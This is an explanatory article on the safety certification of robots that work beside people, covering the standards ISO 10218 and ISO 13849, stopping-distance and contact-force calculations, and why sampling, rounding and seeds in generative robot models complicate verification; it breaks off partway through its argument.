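# Why stochastic generative models make robots that work beside people hard to verify, validate and certify

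## How is a robot that works beside people shown to be safe?

Human–robot collaboration is work in which a person and a robot share a space and a task while the robot is powered and moving. In older factory automation, a fence keeps people out of the robot's reach, and a switch on the gate stops the machine when someone enters. A collaborative application has no fence, or only part of one, so its builders must show by other means that the robot will not injure people nearby. International standards set out how to do this, including which hazards to look for, how reliable the stopping circuits must be, and how hard the arm may press against a hand. Engineers developed this procedure for robots that execute a program written by a person, but some newer robots take their movements from a generative model, which learns a probability distribution from data and samples from it to produce outputs.

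For example, a robot arm might be fixed to one side of a wide workbench. It lifts a metal housing from a tray, swings it across the bench at up to one metre per second and holds it out. A worker on the far side steps up, takes the housing, and steps back to a fixture to press a bearing into the housing. A sensor tracks the worker's distance from the arm. This cycle repeats several hundred times a shift.

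### Verification, validation and certification

Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. Suppose the specification for the bench requires the arm to stop within 0.3 seconds after braking begins, at full speed and with the heaviest housing in the gripper. An engineer runs the arm at full speed with that housing, triggers a stop and times it. If the arm stops in 0.28 seconds, it passes. The test doesn't check whether 0.3 seconds is the right limit.

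Validation checks that the system, as specified and built, is safe and fit for its real use. Our arm could pass every verification test and still fail validation, because the specification itself could be wrong. The sensor might cover the floor in front of the bench, as specified, while the worker leans across the bench with their head well forward of their feet. The housings might arrive from the foundry with a sharp burr. Workers in a hurry might grab for the part before the arm has stopped.

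Certification is a formal statement, often by an independent body, that a product meets a standard or a law. It does not itself make the product safer, and a certificate is only as reliable as the verification and validation behind it. The certificate covers only the configuration that the assessor examined.

*Verification of deciding requirements*, a guide by Gleirscher and Calinescu of the University of York, shows how the first two activities fit together. It deals with the controller that switches a shared work cell into a safer mode when, say, an operator enters at the wrong moment. The engineers model the robot, the operator and the other machines mathematically, then use a program called a model checker to explore the whole model and establish that the controller meets its requirements. Most of the randomness in the model comes from the operator, who sometimes deviates from what the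 designers expect. The result assumes that the sensors dependably report who is where, that the trained operator behaves within reasonable limits, and that the actuators carry out a stop signal within milliseconds. Model checking cannot establish these assumptions, so the engineers then test the controller in a physical demonstrator.

### From hazard to safety function

The conventional route starts with a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. The manufacturer assesses the bare arm, which the law treats as partly completed machinery because it has no gripper and no job yet. The integrator, the firm that turns the arm into a working installation, assesses that installation. For each hazard, the assessor combines the severity of the possible injury with its probability. *Standards Functional Safety and Risk Assessment*, by the safety-controls maker Pilz, breaks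 that probability down into how often and how long people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether a person could avoid it. At the bench, one hazard is that a finger could be caught between the housing and the bench top. The injury would be painful and perhaps lasting, the exposure is constant, and a worker has little chance of pulling away in time.

The assessor then reduces the risk in a fixed order. The first step is to change the design, for example by rounding the gripper's edges or keeping the arm's path well above the bench. Protective devices and control functions come second, and warnings and instructions come last. Most of what follows concerns the second stage and its central concept, the safety function, which is a function whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury. The standard example is a protective stop.

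ISO 13849-1 governs the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, and its 2023 edition is strict about how designers describe those functions. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, lists what each description must contain, including the event that triggers the function, the reaction that leads to the safe state, the time allowed for that reaction, the operating modes in which the function is active, the behaviour when power fails, and the conditions for restarting. For the bench, one entry might read, "In automatic mode, when the worker comes closer than the protective distance, the arm comes to a stop within 0.4 seconds and holds its position until the distance is restored." Someone other than the designer should ideally read that entry closely, and DGUV notes that a review must take place before design begins,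 while a specification error is still cheap to correct.

Each entry also has a required performance level (PL), from a to e, with e the most reliable. A parallel standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SIL), which run from 1 to 3 for machinery. If a standard for that type of machine sets the level, the designer uses it. Otherwise the designer derives the level from the risk assessment, so a function that protects against a crushed hand must be more reliable than one that protects against a bruise.

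### What a performance level measures

Each performance level (PL) corresponds to a range of PFH, the probability per hour of a dangerous failure of the safety function. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the arm unable to stop when the worker steps in, so a fault that merely halts the arm for no reason doesn't count. ISO 13849-1 assigns PL b to functions with a PFH from 3 × 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵, and PL d to those from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶. In continuous operation, PL b means one dangerous failure in roughly 11 to 38 years, and PL d one in roughly 114 to 1,140 years. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives a range of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ for PL e, the highest level.

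Engineers calculate the probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFH) because they can't watch a stop circuit for 114 years to measure it. The calculation uses the failure rates of the components, how they are wired together, and how well the system checks itself. The wiring is classified into five architecture categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, so the safety function is lost if that channel fails. Category 1 also requires well-tried components and principles. Category 2 has a single channel that is tested regularly. In Category 3 the function survives any single fault, usually because a second channel can stop the machine alone. Category 4 must also withstand an accumulation of undetected faults.

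Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own checks catch. If a relay fails dangerously once in a million hours, and the checks catch 99 per cent of those failures and stop the arm each time, an undetected failure occurs once in a hundred million hours. DGUV gives 60 per cent for low coverage and 99 per cent for high coverage. Category 2 requires low coverage in every part of the channel, while the calculation for Category 4 uses high coverage. The Category 2 test must run at least a hundred times as often as the machine needs the safety function, or run when the function is needed and still prevent the harm.

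A safety function is a chain of sensor, logic and switch, whose failure rates add up. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), who work for Siemens, quote the failure rates for a Siemens emergency stop. The stop button and its wiring contribute 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and the safety controller with its input and output modules contributes 5.00 × 10⁻⁹. Together these account for about six per cent of the failure rate that PL e allows, not counting the two contactors that cut the power. One weak part can lower the rating of the whole function. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives the example of an arm whose own stop reaches PL b and whose gripper stop reaches PL c. If the two have to act in series and the designer lacks their exact failure rates, the combination can be rated PL b at most.

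The PFH covers random hardware failures. It leaves out systematic failures, which come from a fault in design or specification and recur whenever the same conditions do. If the integrator programs the wrong protective distance at the bench, the arm will stop too late on every approach at full speed, and so will every copy of the installation, however reliable the relays are. A failure rate can't describe such faults, so ISO 13849-1 addresses them through a functional safety plan, reviews and, for software, a development cycle that pairs each stage of design with a check. DGUV points out that the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. A performance level therefore rests on a calculation for random failures and on good working practice for systematic ones. The reliance on working practice is easy to overlook when the certificate shows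 only a single letter.

### From testing to a signature

Once the installation is complete, the integrator checks it against each requirement. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has a table that pairs each requirement with methods such as inspection, practical test, measurement and document review. These checks include timing stops, walking and leaning into the sensor's field from awkward angles, pulling a cable to see whether the system detects the fault, and measuring how hard the arm presses on a dummy hand. For robots that have no built-in function to limit stopping time or distance, the manufacturer must supply stopping data at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of speed, load and reach.

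The last step is conformity assessment. In the European Union, the maker of the bare arm issues a declaration of incorporation. The integrator compiles the technical file for the finished machine, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. Most machinery doesn't require an outside body to take part, though manufacturers commonly buy independent certificates for safety controllers, scanners and the arm's own safety functions. EU law sets further conditions for some safety functions built on machine learning. In North America, the United States adopted the earlier edition of ISO 10218 as R15.06 and Canada adopted it as Z434. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reported that both countries were working on adopting the new edition.

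### What changed in 2025

ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025, fourteen years after the previous one. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions clause by clause and finds that the core chapter of Part 1, on design and risk reduction, is about three times as long as before. Part 1 used to require just a few safety functions and now requires more than twenty, according to *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* by Universal Robots, which makes collaborative arms. Both parts also gained cybersecurity requirements. The chapter on risk assessment shrank because it now just refers to ISO 12100, but Part 2 now lists 22 tasks that the integrator has to consider, from commissioning to disposal, up from ten.

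The best-known change is that ISO has dropped the phrase "collaborative robot". In the introduction to Part 2, ISO (2025) explains that only an application can be "developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application". The same arm may be harmless when it hands over a foam block and dangerous when it hands over a knife, so certifying the arm alone cannot establish whether the bench is safe. ISO's definition of a robot application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the arm and gripper, so the integrator validates an arm doing a particular job with a particular program.

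The new edition also includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that had given integrators their only detailed rules for sharing a workspace with a robot. The specification's method for calculating protective distances is now binding. Its tables of permissible contact forces are in an annex that remains informative, meaning advisory, but the main text refers to them and requires integrators to measure forces and pressures. An integrator who wanted to use other limits would have to justify them.

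ISO (2025) lists the division of robots into two classes as one of the main changes to Part 1. A Class I robot has moving parts of no more than 10 kg, cannot exceed 250 millimetres per second, and cannot press with more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Its construction must keep it within these limits without any safety function. All other robots are Class II. Safety functions need PL b or SIL 1 in Class I, and PL d or SIL 2 in Class II. Our bench arm moves at a metre per second, so it is in Class II.

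Under the 2011 edition, every robot had to meet PL d with a Category 3 architecture, or SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault. Ferraro and colleagues, who work for Italy's workplace insurance institute, describe a new alternative for Class II. A manufacturer may use the simpler Category 2, which has no second channel, if the probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFH) stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, or about one failure in 258 years. They are less comfortable with Class I. The 50-newton limit is below the pain threshold for every body part in the study ISO relied on, but a weak arm can still carry a hot or sharp tool. An integrator who buys a Class I arm with PL b safety functions for a risky job may have to add external protection to reach the performance level the job requires.

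### Keeping a distance and limiting the force

Two methods provide most of the protection when a person and a moving robot arm share a space. In speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the robot slows or stops to always keep a protective distance from the person. In power and force limiting (PFL), the robot may touch the person, but its design keeps the forces and pressures of contact below limits set for each part of the body.

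The reasoning behind SSM is a worst case. Suppose the worker starts walking towards the arm at the very moment the arm is moving towards the worker. The sensor and controller need some time to react, during which both keep going. Then the arm brakes while the worker walks on. The protective distance has to cover all of this, with something to spare:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the reaction time, T_s is the stopping time, B is the distance the robot covers while braking, and C is an allowance for sensor error and for a hand or arm that reaches ahead of the body. The sum below uses illustrative figures for the bench.

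| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Worker walks on until the arm stands still | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| Arm moves on before braking starts | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Arm brakes to standstill | measured | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | set by the integrator | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance | | 1.09 m |

The worker's walking accounts for more than half of the total. Faster brakes help mainly by giving the worker less time to approach.

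An arm can slow down instead of stopping when a worker comes within 1.09 metres, because a slower arm needs less room. The formula also gives the highest permitted speed at a given distance. With the same braking strength, the arm can move at up to about 0.65 metres per second when the worker is 0.8 metres away, and the permitted speed falls to zero at 0.36 metres. Under SSM alone, the arm must therefore be stationary whenever the worker at the bench takes the housing from it.

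This caution reduces output. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated a 15,000-second pick-and-place task in which a recorded person moved around the robot. A conventional speed and separation monitoring (SSM) module, which assumed that the person was always approaching at 1.6 metres per second, held the arm to 15 per cent of its planned speed on average, and the arm finished 41 laps. With one of their controllers, which predicts the closest approach from the person's measured motion and can steer the arm aside, it finished 994 laps but strayed far from the planned path. Integrators also face pressure to avoid lost output, which explains much of the interest in letting the arm keep moving near people.

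Power and force limiting (PFL) allows contact between the robot and a person. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes two kinds of contact, and the 2025 edition keeps the distinction. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part against something and the person cannot pull away. In transient contact, it strikes a body part that is free to recoil. The 2016 tables cover 29 locations on the body, and Hartmann and colleagues report that the values carried over unchanged. The limit for the hand and fingers is 140 newtons when clamped and 280 when struck, and for the forearm it is 160 and 320. The limit for the face is 65 newtons when clamped, and transient contact is not permitted. The new edition also requires a separate risk assessment wherever the head could be hit. Pressure has its own limits, because a force that is harmless from a padded surface can cut when applied by an edge. All these limits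 are set roughly where pain begins, well below the level that causes serious injury.

The 2016 specification also shows how to convert a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the body part as a mass on a spring, so the highest permissible impact speed is v = F / √(μk), where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the combined effective mass of the body part and the robot. For a robot arm with an effective mass of 12 kg, the speed limit would be about 1.35 metres per second for contact with the hand, which is light and moves out of the way. It would be only about 0.58 metres per second for the chest, which has the same transient force limit of 280 newtons but far more mass behind it. If the worker might lean in over the bench, the lower limit applies.

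The standard requires the integrator to measure contact, not just calculate it. The measurements are taken where the worst contact could occur, using an instrument whose springs and padding imitate the relevant part of the body. Hartmann and colleagues observe that choosing those places takes experience. The integrator finds where the arm's path passes close to the bench top or the fixture and considers what a hand might be doing there.

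### What the route takes for granted

That last step works only because the integrator knows the path. The whole route depends on somebody being able to write down in advance what the machine will do. This requirement is explicit for safety functions, each of which has a trigger, a reaction and a time limit. It applies more loosely to the ordinary task program. No performance level applies to the program, and the safety functions exist partly so that it need not be perfect, but the risk assessment and the choice of measuring points start from a known task, with known movements and parts.

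The tests also have to be repeatable. An integrator may time a few dozen stops in an afternoon and rely on the results for years. This is reasonable if stops under the same load and at the same speed vary only slightly, so that a few severe cases can represent all the milder ones. Wear and breakage change how the hardware behaves over time, but the failure rates in the PFH calculation account for them.

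Then there is the safe state, the condition to which a safety function brings the machine. For an arm on a bench it is standstill, and the usual way to get there is to remove energy. In its draft revision of the companion standard ISO 13849-2, ISO (2026) lists this among the basic safety principles and makes an exception where the loss of energy itself creates a hazard, as when a clamp lets go of a workpiece. The bench arm needs a gripper that holds on when the power fails and brakes that keep the arm from sagging. It also needs some way for people to push it aside by hand, in case it has stopped on somebody's fingers. These are awkward details, but engineers have known how to handle them for decades. (Legged robots are a harder case, as Ding and colleagues stress, because they fall over when the power goes.)

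Finally, the machine in use has to match the one that the integrator validated. The 2025 edition calls for checksums on safety settings, so that nobody can alter a speed limit unnoticed, and manufacturers must tell integrators which tests to repeat after a hardware or software change that could affect a safety function. A new workpiece also counts as a change, because the workpiece is part of the application. If the foundry starts to supply the housing with a sharper flange, the integrator has to measure the contact pressure again.

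## Where does the randomness in a generative robot model come from?

The bench arm repeats its swing because somebody wrote down the positions it passes through, which nobody does for a generative model. According to *A Systematic Review of Safety-Driven Approaches in Human–Robot Collaborative Systems* (Khan, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), such models are "inherently stochastic and non-deterministic", which complicates verification, validation and certification. A stochastic model draws its outputs at random by design, while a non-deterministic system can give different outputs for identical inputs, whatever the cause. Engineers can remove more of both than the word "inherently" suggests, but a good deal of variation remains.

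### Four kinds of model at the bench

Suppose the worker says, "Pass me the next one, but skip any that are scratched." A language-model planner can turn that sentence into a list of steps. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In SayCan, a language model acts as the high-level planner, and in Code as Policies, it writes a short robot program. SayCan's model doesn't sample. It scores a fixed list of skills, the software combines each score with an estimate of whether the skill would work at that moment, and the robot performs the skill with the highest combined score. A planner that writes its own plan or program usually samples the text, which calls skills such as "pick" or "hand over" that ordinary motion software carries out. A different sample may send the arm to a different housing, or to the worker too early, but the movement within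 each skill can be as repeatable as before.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions, using an image encoder, a language model and an action decoder. Li and colleagues describe several types of decoder. Some divide the range of each command into bins and generate bin numbers one after another, as a language model generates words. Others calculate the commands directly, which does not require sampling. A third type uses a method called flow matching, which starts from random numbers and transforms them into commands. Whether a VLA is stochastic therefore depends on its decoder and its settings.

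Diffusion and flow policies also turn random numbers into movement, whether or not a language model precedes them. (A policy is the function that turns a robot's observations and instructions into actions.) These policies sample a short sequence of commands, called an action chunk. In *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026), each command has seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. A conventional controller converts these into joint movements.

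Predictors of human motion instead sample the worker's next movement. Khan and colleagues describe diffusion models that generate hypothetical paths for a person, so that the robot can avoid a collision before it is imminent. The model's output goes to a planner, not to the motors, and the planner slows the arm or steers it aside. The arm may brake if a sample shows the worker reaching for the housing, but carry on if it shows the worker turning back to the fixture.

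### From scores to words

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the plan so far reads "The arm should now" and there are only three possible continuations.

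| Continuation | Score | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hand over | 2 | 51% | 67% | 87% |
| wait | 1 | 31% | 24% | 12% |
| return | 0 | 19% | 9% | 2% |

The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it selects "hand over" if the number is below 0.67, "wait" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "return" if it is higher. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the token with the highest score. At temperature zero, the software skips the draw and always selects that token.

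The model adds each selected token to the text before computing scores for the next one, so an early draw affects everything that follows. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁹⁴ different sequences. Most are gibberish with negligible probability, but even the plausible plans are too numerous to list. They also describe how a small difference in wording grows as the surrounding software parses the text into an action, the action changes the situation, and the next call to the model starts from that new situation.

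A VLA that generates bin numbers goes through the same steps. If its decoder divides ten centimetres of travel into 256 bins, each bin is about 0.4 millimetres wide, so drawing a neighbouring bin hardly matters. Sampling is more likely to cause trouble when two distant groups of bins both have a high probability.

### From noise to movement

Diffusion came to robot control from image generation. For training, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, took action sequences that people had demonstrated, added random noise to the numbers, and taught a network to estimate that noise from the corrupted sequence and the camera images. At run time the policy begins with nothing but noise. To plan sixteen commands of seven numbers each, it draws 112 random numbers, which would make the arm twitch if anyone sent them to the motors. The software then cleans them up in rounds:

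A_(k−1) = α × (A_k − γ × ε(O, A_k, k) + fresh noise)

A_k is the action sequence with k rounds left, O is what the robot observes, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and α and γ control the size of each correction. After the last round, the numbers form a smooth movement. On a real robot, ten rounds took a tenth of a second.

Randomness enters this procedure through the starting numbers and the fresh noise added in every round. Chi and colleagues ran their robots with DDIM, a faster variant that leaves out the fresh noise. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (Patil, Biza and colleagues, 2026) points out that the starting numbers are then the only random part of the policy.

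Flow policies have the same property. In training, the software blends a demonstrated action a with random noise z, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise towards the action. At run time, the policy starts at a random z and follows the learned directions in small steps. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) uses nine steps in most of its experiments. This calculation is an ordinary function, a = π(z, o), where o is the observation, so the same z and o always give the same action, apart from rounding. All the randomness is in z, which the software draws before the network runs.

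The robot usually executes only the first part of each chunk before it plans again. If the arm receives ten commands a second and carries out eight before replanning, it moves for 0.8 seconds without using a new image. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.3 metres in that time. Chi and colleagues accept some such delay because sampling each command separately can make the arm jitter between two ways of doing the task.

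### Why sample at all?

Suppose that a parts bin stands in the middle of the bench. Half of the demonstrators steer the arm 20 centimetres to the left of it and half steer 20 centimetres to the right. A policy that must give a single answer x, and whose training minimises the squared error, faces an average error of

½(x + 20)² + ½(x − 20)² = x² + 400

The minimum is at x = 0, where the bin stands, so the average of the demonstrations is a collision even though every one of them was safe. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a navigation task in which deterministic policies can run into obstacles for this reason.

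Sampling lets a flow policy map some starting numbers to the left-hand route and others to the right-hand route. Jia and colleagues observe that the flow network also averages during training, and that only the random start keeps the routes apart. But the network is a continuous function of its starting numbers, so a few starts between those that lead left and those that lead right must lead into the bin. Training can make that band of starts very narrow but can't eliminate it.

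Sampling can also produce movements that nobody demonstrated. Patil and colleagues trained a policy to steer past three rows of obstacles, using demonstrations that followed two families of routes. The policy often took routes that belonged to neither family.

Robots need this randomness less than the bin example suggests, according to Pan and colleagues. They compared flow policies with plain regression policies built on the same networks across 28 common benchmarks. The flow policies were more than five per cent better on only a handful, mostly tasks that demand high precision. They also replaced the random start with zeros. Success stayed at 97 per cent on a task of pushing a T-shaped block and at 99 per cent on a kitchen task, and fell from 80 to 78 per cent on hanging up a tool. When they drew many samples in deliberately ambiguous situations, the actions formed a single cluster. One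 of those situations came from the block-pushing task, which Chi and colleagues had used to show that a policy could go either left or right.

Pan and colleagues attribute the success of generative policies to noise during training combined with a calculation in several supervised steps. Their own two-step policy has both, uses no randomness at run time, and performs about as well as the flow policies. This seems to me strong evidence about the benchmarks, but weaker evidence about tasks where the demonstrations diverge. Jia and colleagues built such a task, with four routes, and a deterministic policy tended to use only one, though one is enough if it is clear of the bin. Their own method uses a random start only at junctions, and elsewhere starts from the robot's recent movements. In trials on real robots, it raised success by about 17 per cent over a standard flow policy and cut computing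 time by 83 per cent. A designer who wants a collaborative robot to sample less, or not at all, therefore has workable options, although these benchmarks measure task success and not how close the arm came to a person.

### Arithmetic that depends on the queue

Even with the temperature set to zero, so that nothing is drawn at random, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

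*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the order changes because it depends on how many requests the server handles together, which is called the batch size. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which the parallel processors inside a graphics chip finish their work, but the post shows that this doesn't affect a language model's usual calculations. With one request, the chip may split a sum of four numbers between two processors and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each processor has enough work, so it adds one request's numbers from left to right. The two results can differ in the last digits, and the user can't control how busy the server is.

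To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics chip, with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

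The fix slowed the server down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The later work has reduced the cost, though the figures come from different models and baselines:

- SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, adopted the batch-invariant approach, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, puts the resulting slowdown at about 34 per cent, against 62 per cent for the improved version from Thinking Machines Lab.
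- Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that a single request for deterministic output could still cut the throughput of an SGLang server by 56 per cent, because every other request had to use the slow kernels too. Their system generates text at full speed, rechecks it in blocks of fixed size and redoes any part that differs, so only the requests that need determinism pay for it.
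- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, keep the fast kernels and pad the batch to a constant size, which raised throughput by 15 to 324 per cent over batch-invariant methods.
- Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, fix the shape of the calculation for the protected request, and report 0.5 to 0.8 per cent more delay than standard batching in the PyTorch software.

How much a robot model's output varies depends partly on where the model runs. On a shared server, a planner's requests can be batched with other people's, which can change its output. Qi and colleagues tested 188 queries in which a language model has to call a software function, much as a planner calls a robot skill, and a change in the batch altered the call in two of them. A policy on the arm's own computer normally handles one request at a time, so the batch size stays the same, but its output can still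 vary. On one type of Nvidia chip, Qi and colleagues got different texts when they repeated a single request, until they switched off one of Nvidia's software components. A score had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to reverse the order of two tokens.

Rounding matters in near-ties of this sort. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted sizeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 shifted very little. A planner that gives "hand over" and "wait" about equal probability may therefore choose differently on a repeat run, while one that gives a single step a probability near 1 will usually choose it again.

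### Cameras, clocks and new weights

Variation also comes from two sources besides sampling and rounding. One is the physical world. A camera pixel may flicker, the housing may lie a millimetre further to the left, or the computer may take a few milliseconds longer, so that the next image shows the worker's hand in a new place. Each of these changes gives a new input to a policy that computes every movement from images, while a conventional program that ignores the camera is unaffected.

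Even simulated pictures can vary enough to affect a model's scores. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran published models with the official model files and seeds, yet the scores on three household tasks differed from the published ones by more than 27 per cent. The suspected cause is the simulator, which can slightly alter lighting, shadows or the look of objects from run to run.

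The other source is a change of weights, the learned numbers that define the model. The weights stay fixed until somebody installs new ones, but an update can change the model's behaviour everywhere, including in situations the update was not meant to affect. Retraining on the same data doesn't restore the old model either. Hatta gives several reasons, including the random order in which training software presents the data and the order in which the chip adds numbers. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested two diffusion policies, trained on the same 100 demonstrations with different training randomness, on a cheap physical arm. One succeeded in six of ten trials and the other in none. With 200 demonstrations the ranking reversed, to three successes and seven.

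### What a fixed seed achieves

A pseudo-random generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always yields the same series of numbers. Hydari and Iqbal state that if the generator's state, the weights, the input, the sampling procedure and the numerical environment are all fixed, the output is a deterministic function of them. An integrator who has stored the camera images, the seed and the software versions can therefore replay a decision on the same hardware after an incident and get the same commands. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of chip or kernel version from their guarantee, and *Vosti* (2026) adds that fixed kernels do not help if the software around them supplies a different input.

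If the seed is set only once, at the start of a shift, each handover still starts from different noise, because the first uses up the first few hundred random numbers and the second gets the next few hundred. To give every approach the same starting noise, the software must reset the generator before each call or store one set of numbers and reuse it. Patil and colleagues searched for a good set to store for each task and improved the policy's results on 46 of 51 tasks, including a piston assembly on a real arm.

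In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the simulated scenes were identical in every repetition and only the policy's noise varied. Average success still changed by two to three per cent, and fixing the seed just made the result depend on which seed was chosen. A fixed seed picks one sample for each situation and leaves the rest of the distribution unused. If that sample is bad, the arm will make the same mistake whenever the situation recurs, which is a systematic failure as defined in the previous section.

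Setting the temperature to zero similarly removes the random draw from a language model, but the highest-scoring plan may still be wrong, and rounding can still determine which plan is chosen when two score almost equally. Diffusion and flow policies have no direct equivalent, though starting from zeros instead of random noise comes close.

Fixing the random seed does not guarantee that the robot will repeat a movement. In a = π(z, o), the policy π computes the action a from the noise z and the observation o. The seed fixes z, but the camera supplies a new o on each run. Suppose that, with the stored noise, the result is only narrowly in favour of passing to the left of the parts bin. A slightly brighter reflection on the housing can then send the arm to the right, so an observer at the bench sees two different movements even though the software is deterministic.

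Trials on physical robots vary accordingly. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, one unchanged diffusion policy succeeded in seven of ten trials and, six days later, in two of ten. If the true success rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap that wide only about one time in twenty, so something in the set-up had probably changed as well. Even in simulators, which ought to be easier to control, *Faster and Better?* (2026) found popular robot benchmarks where the same seed could produce a different instruction or arrangement of clutter, because the seed controlled only some of the random choices.

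### Stochastic, non-deterministic, unpredictable, self-changing

Discussions of robot safety often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A flow policy that draws new starting noise before every handover is stochastic. Its designers chose this variation and can remove it by reusing stored noise.

A planner running at temperature zero on a busy server does no random sampling, yet it may output "hand over" on one run and "wait" on another, given the same text and image. Fixing this non-determinism means changing the kernels or how requests are scheduled.

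Behaviour is unpredictable when people cannot foresee it. If low winter sun falls on the metal housing, a policy with fixed noise, fixed weights and exact arithmetic will produce a fully determined movement. Still, nobody can say what that movement will be without running the model on that image. Most of the difficulty with the bench arm would remain as this kind of unpredictability after an engineer removed every random draw. It also affects ordinary neural networks that do no sampling.

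Robots that change their own policies are rarer. If an arm retrains itself each night on the day's handovers, its weights are different in the morning, so measurements taken the day before apply to a different policy. A generative model with frozen weights remains the same policy, however random its outputs. This difference between randomness and self-change matters in law as well as in engineering.

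## Which steps of verification and certification does it break?

The review by Khan and colleagues states that randomness complicates verification, validation and certification, but it cites no results from the 103 studies it covers to support this. In the introduction, the only reference for the statement is *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 machine translation paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most language models. That paper does not discuss certification. The next entry in the reference list is a survey on verifying and validating large language models, so the reference number may be off by one. A few pages later the review repeats the point and cites a survey of diffusion models for images and a paper on anticipating what people will do with nearby objects, neither of which is about certification.

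The 103 studies could hardly have tested the statement anyway. Khan and colleagues included only studies that apply a generative model to a safety problem in human–robot collaboration, and the outcomes they summarise are collision rates, prediction errors, reaction times and trust scores. Twenty-four of the studies used physical robots, 55 used simulation and 24 were purely conceptual. One chart scores each technique for "certification readiness", but the score reflects only how many studies dealt with the subject. When the reviewers explain why certification is difficult, they mostly blame opacity, because assessors need decisions they can trace. They also report that formal certification of such systems does not exist yet, so there is no record of an assessor rejecting one because its outputs are random.

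The review therefore asserts the claim without giving evidence. The claim is also older than generative robots. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019) made it about self-driving cars, whose software can behave differently in almost identical tests. There is a reasonable five-part argument for the claim.

### A passed test need not pass again

Suppose a diffusion policy controls the bench arm. In one situation, with a housing in the tray and the worker still busy at the fixture, three per cent of the random starts send the gripper across to the worker's side too early. An integrator who runs this handover 20 times has a 54 per cent chance (0.97²⁰) of never seeing the error. One run would be enough for a scripted arm, because if it stays on its own side once, it will keep doing so until something wears out or somebody changes the program.

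Failures are also hard to reproduce. An engineer who has seen one early crossing needs 33 attempts on average to see another. Comparisons between software versions become unreliable. If the integrator installs an update that leaves the three per cent rate unchanged and runs the 20 handovers again, one version will show a crossing and the other will not in about half of such comparisons. The update will then seem to have caused or fixed a fault that it did not affect.

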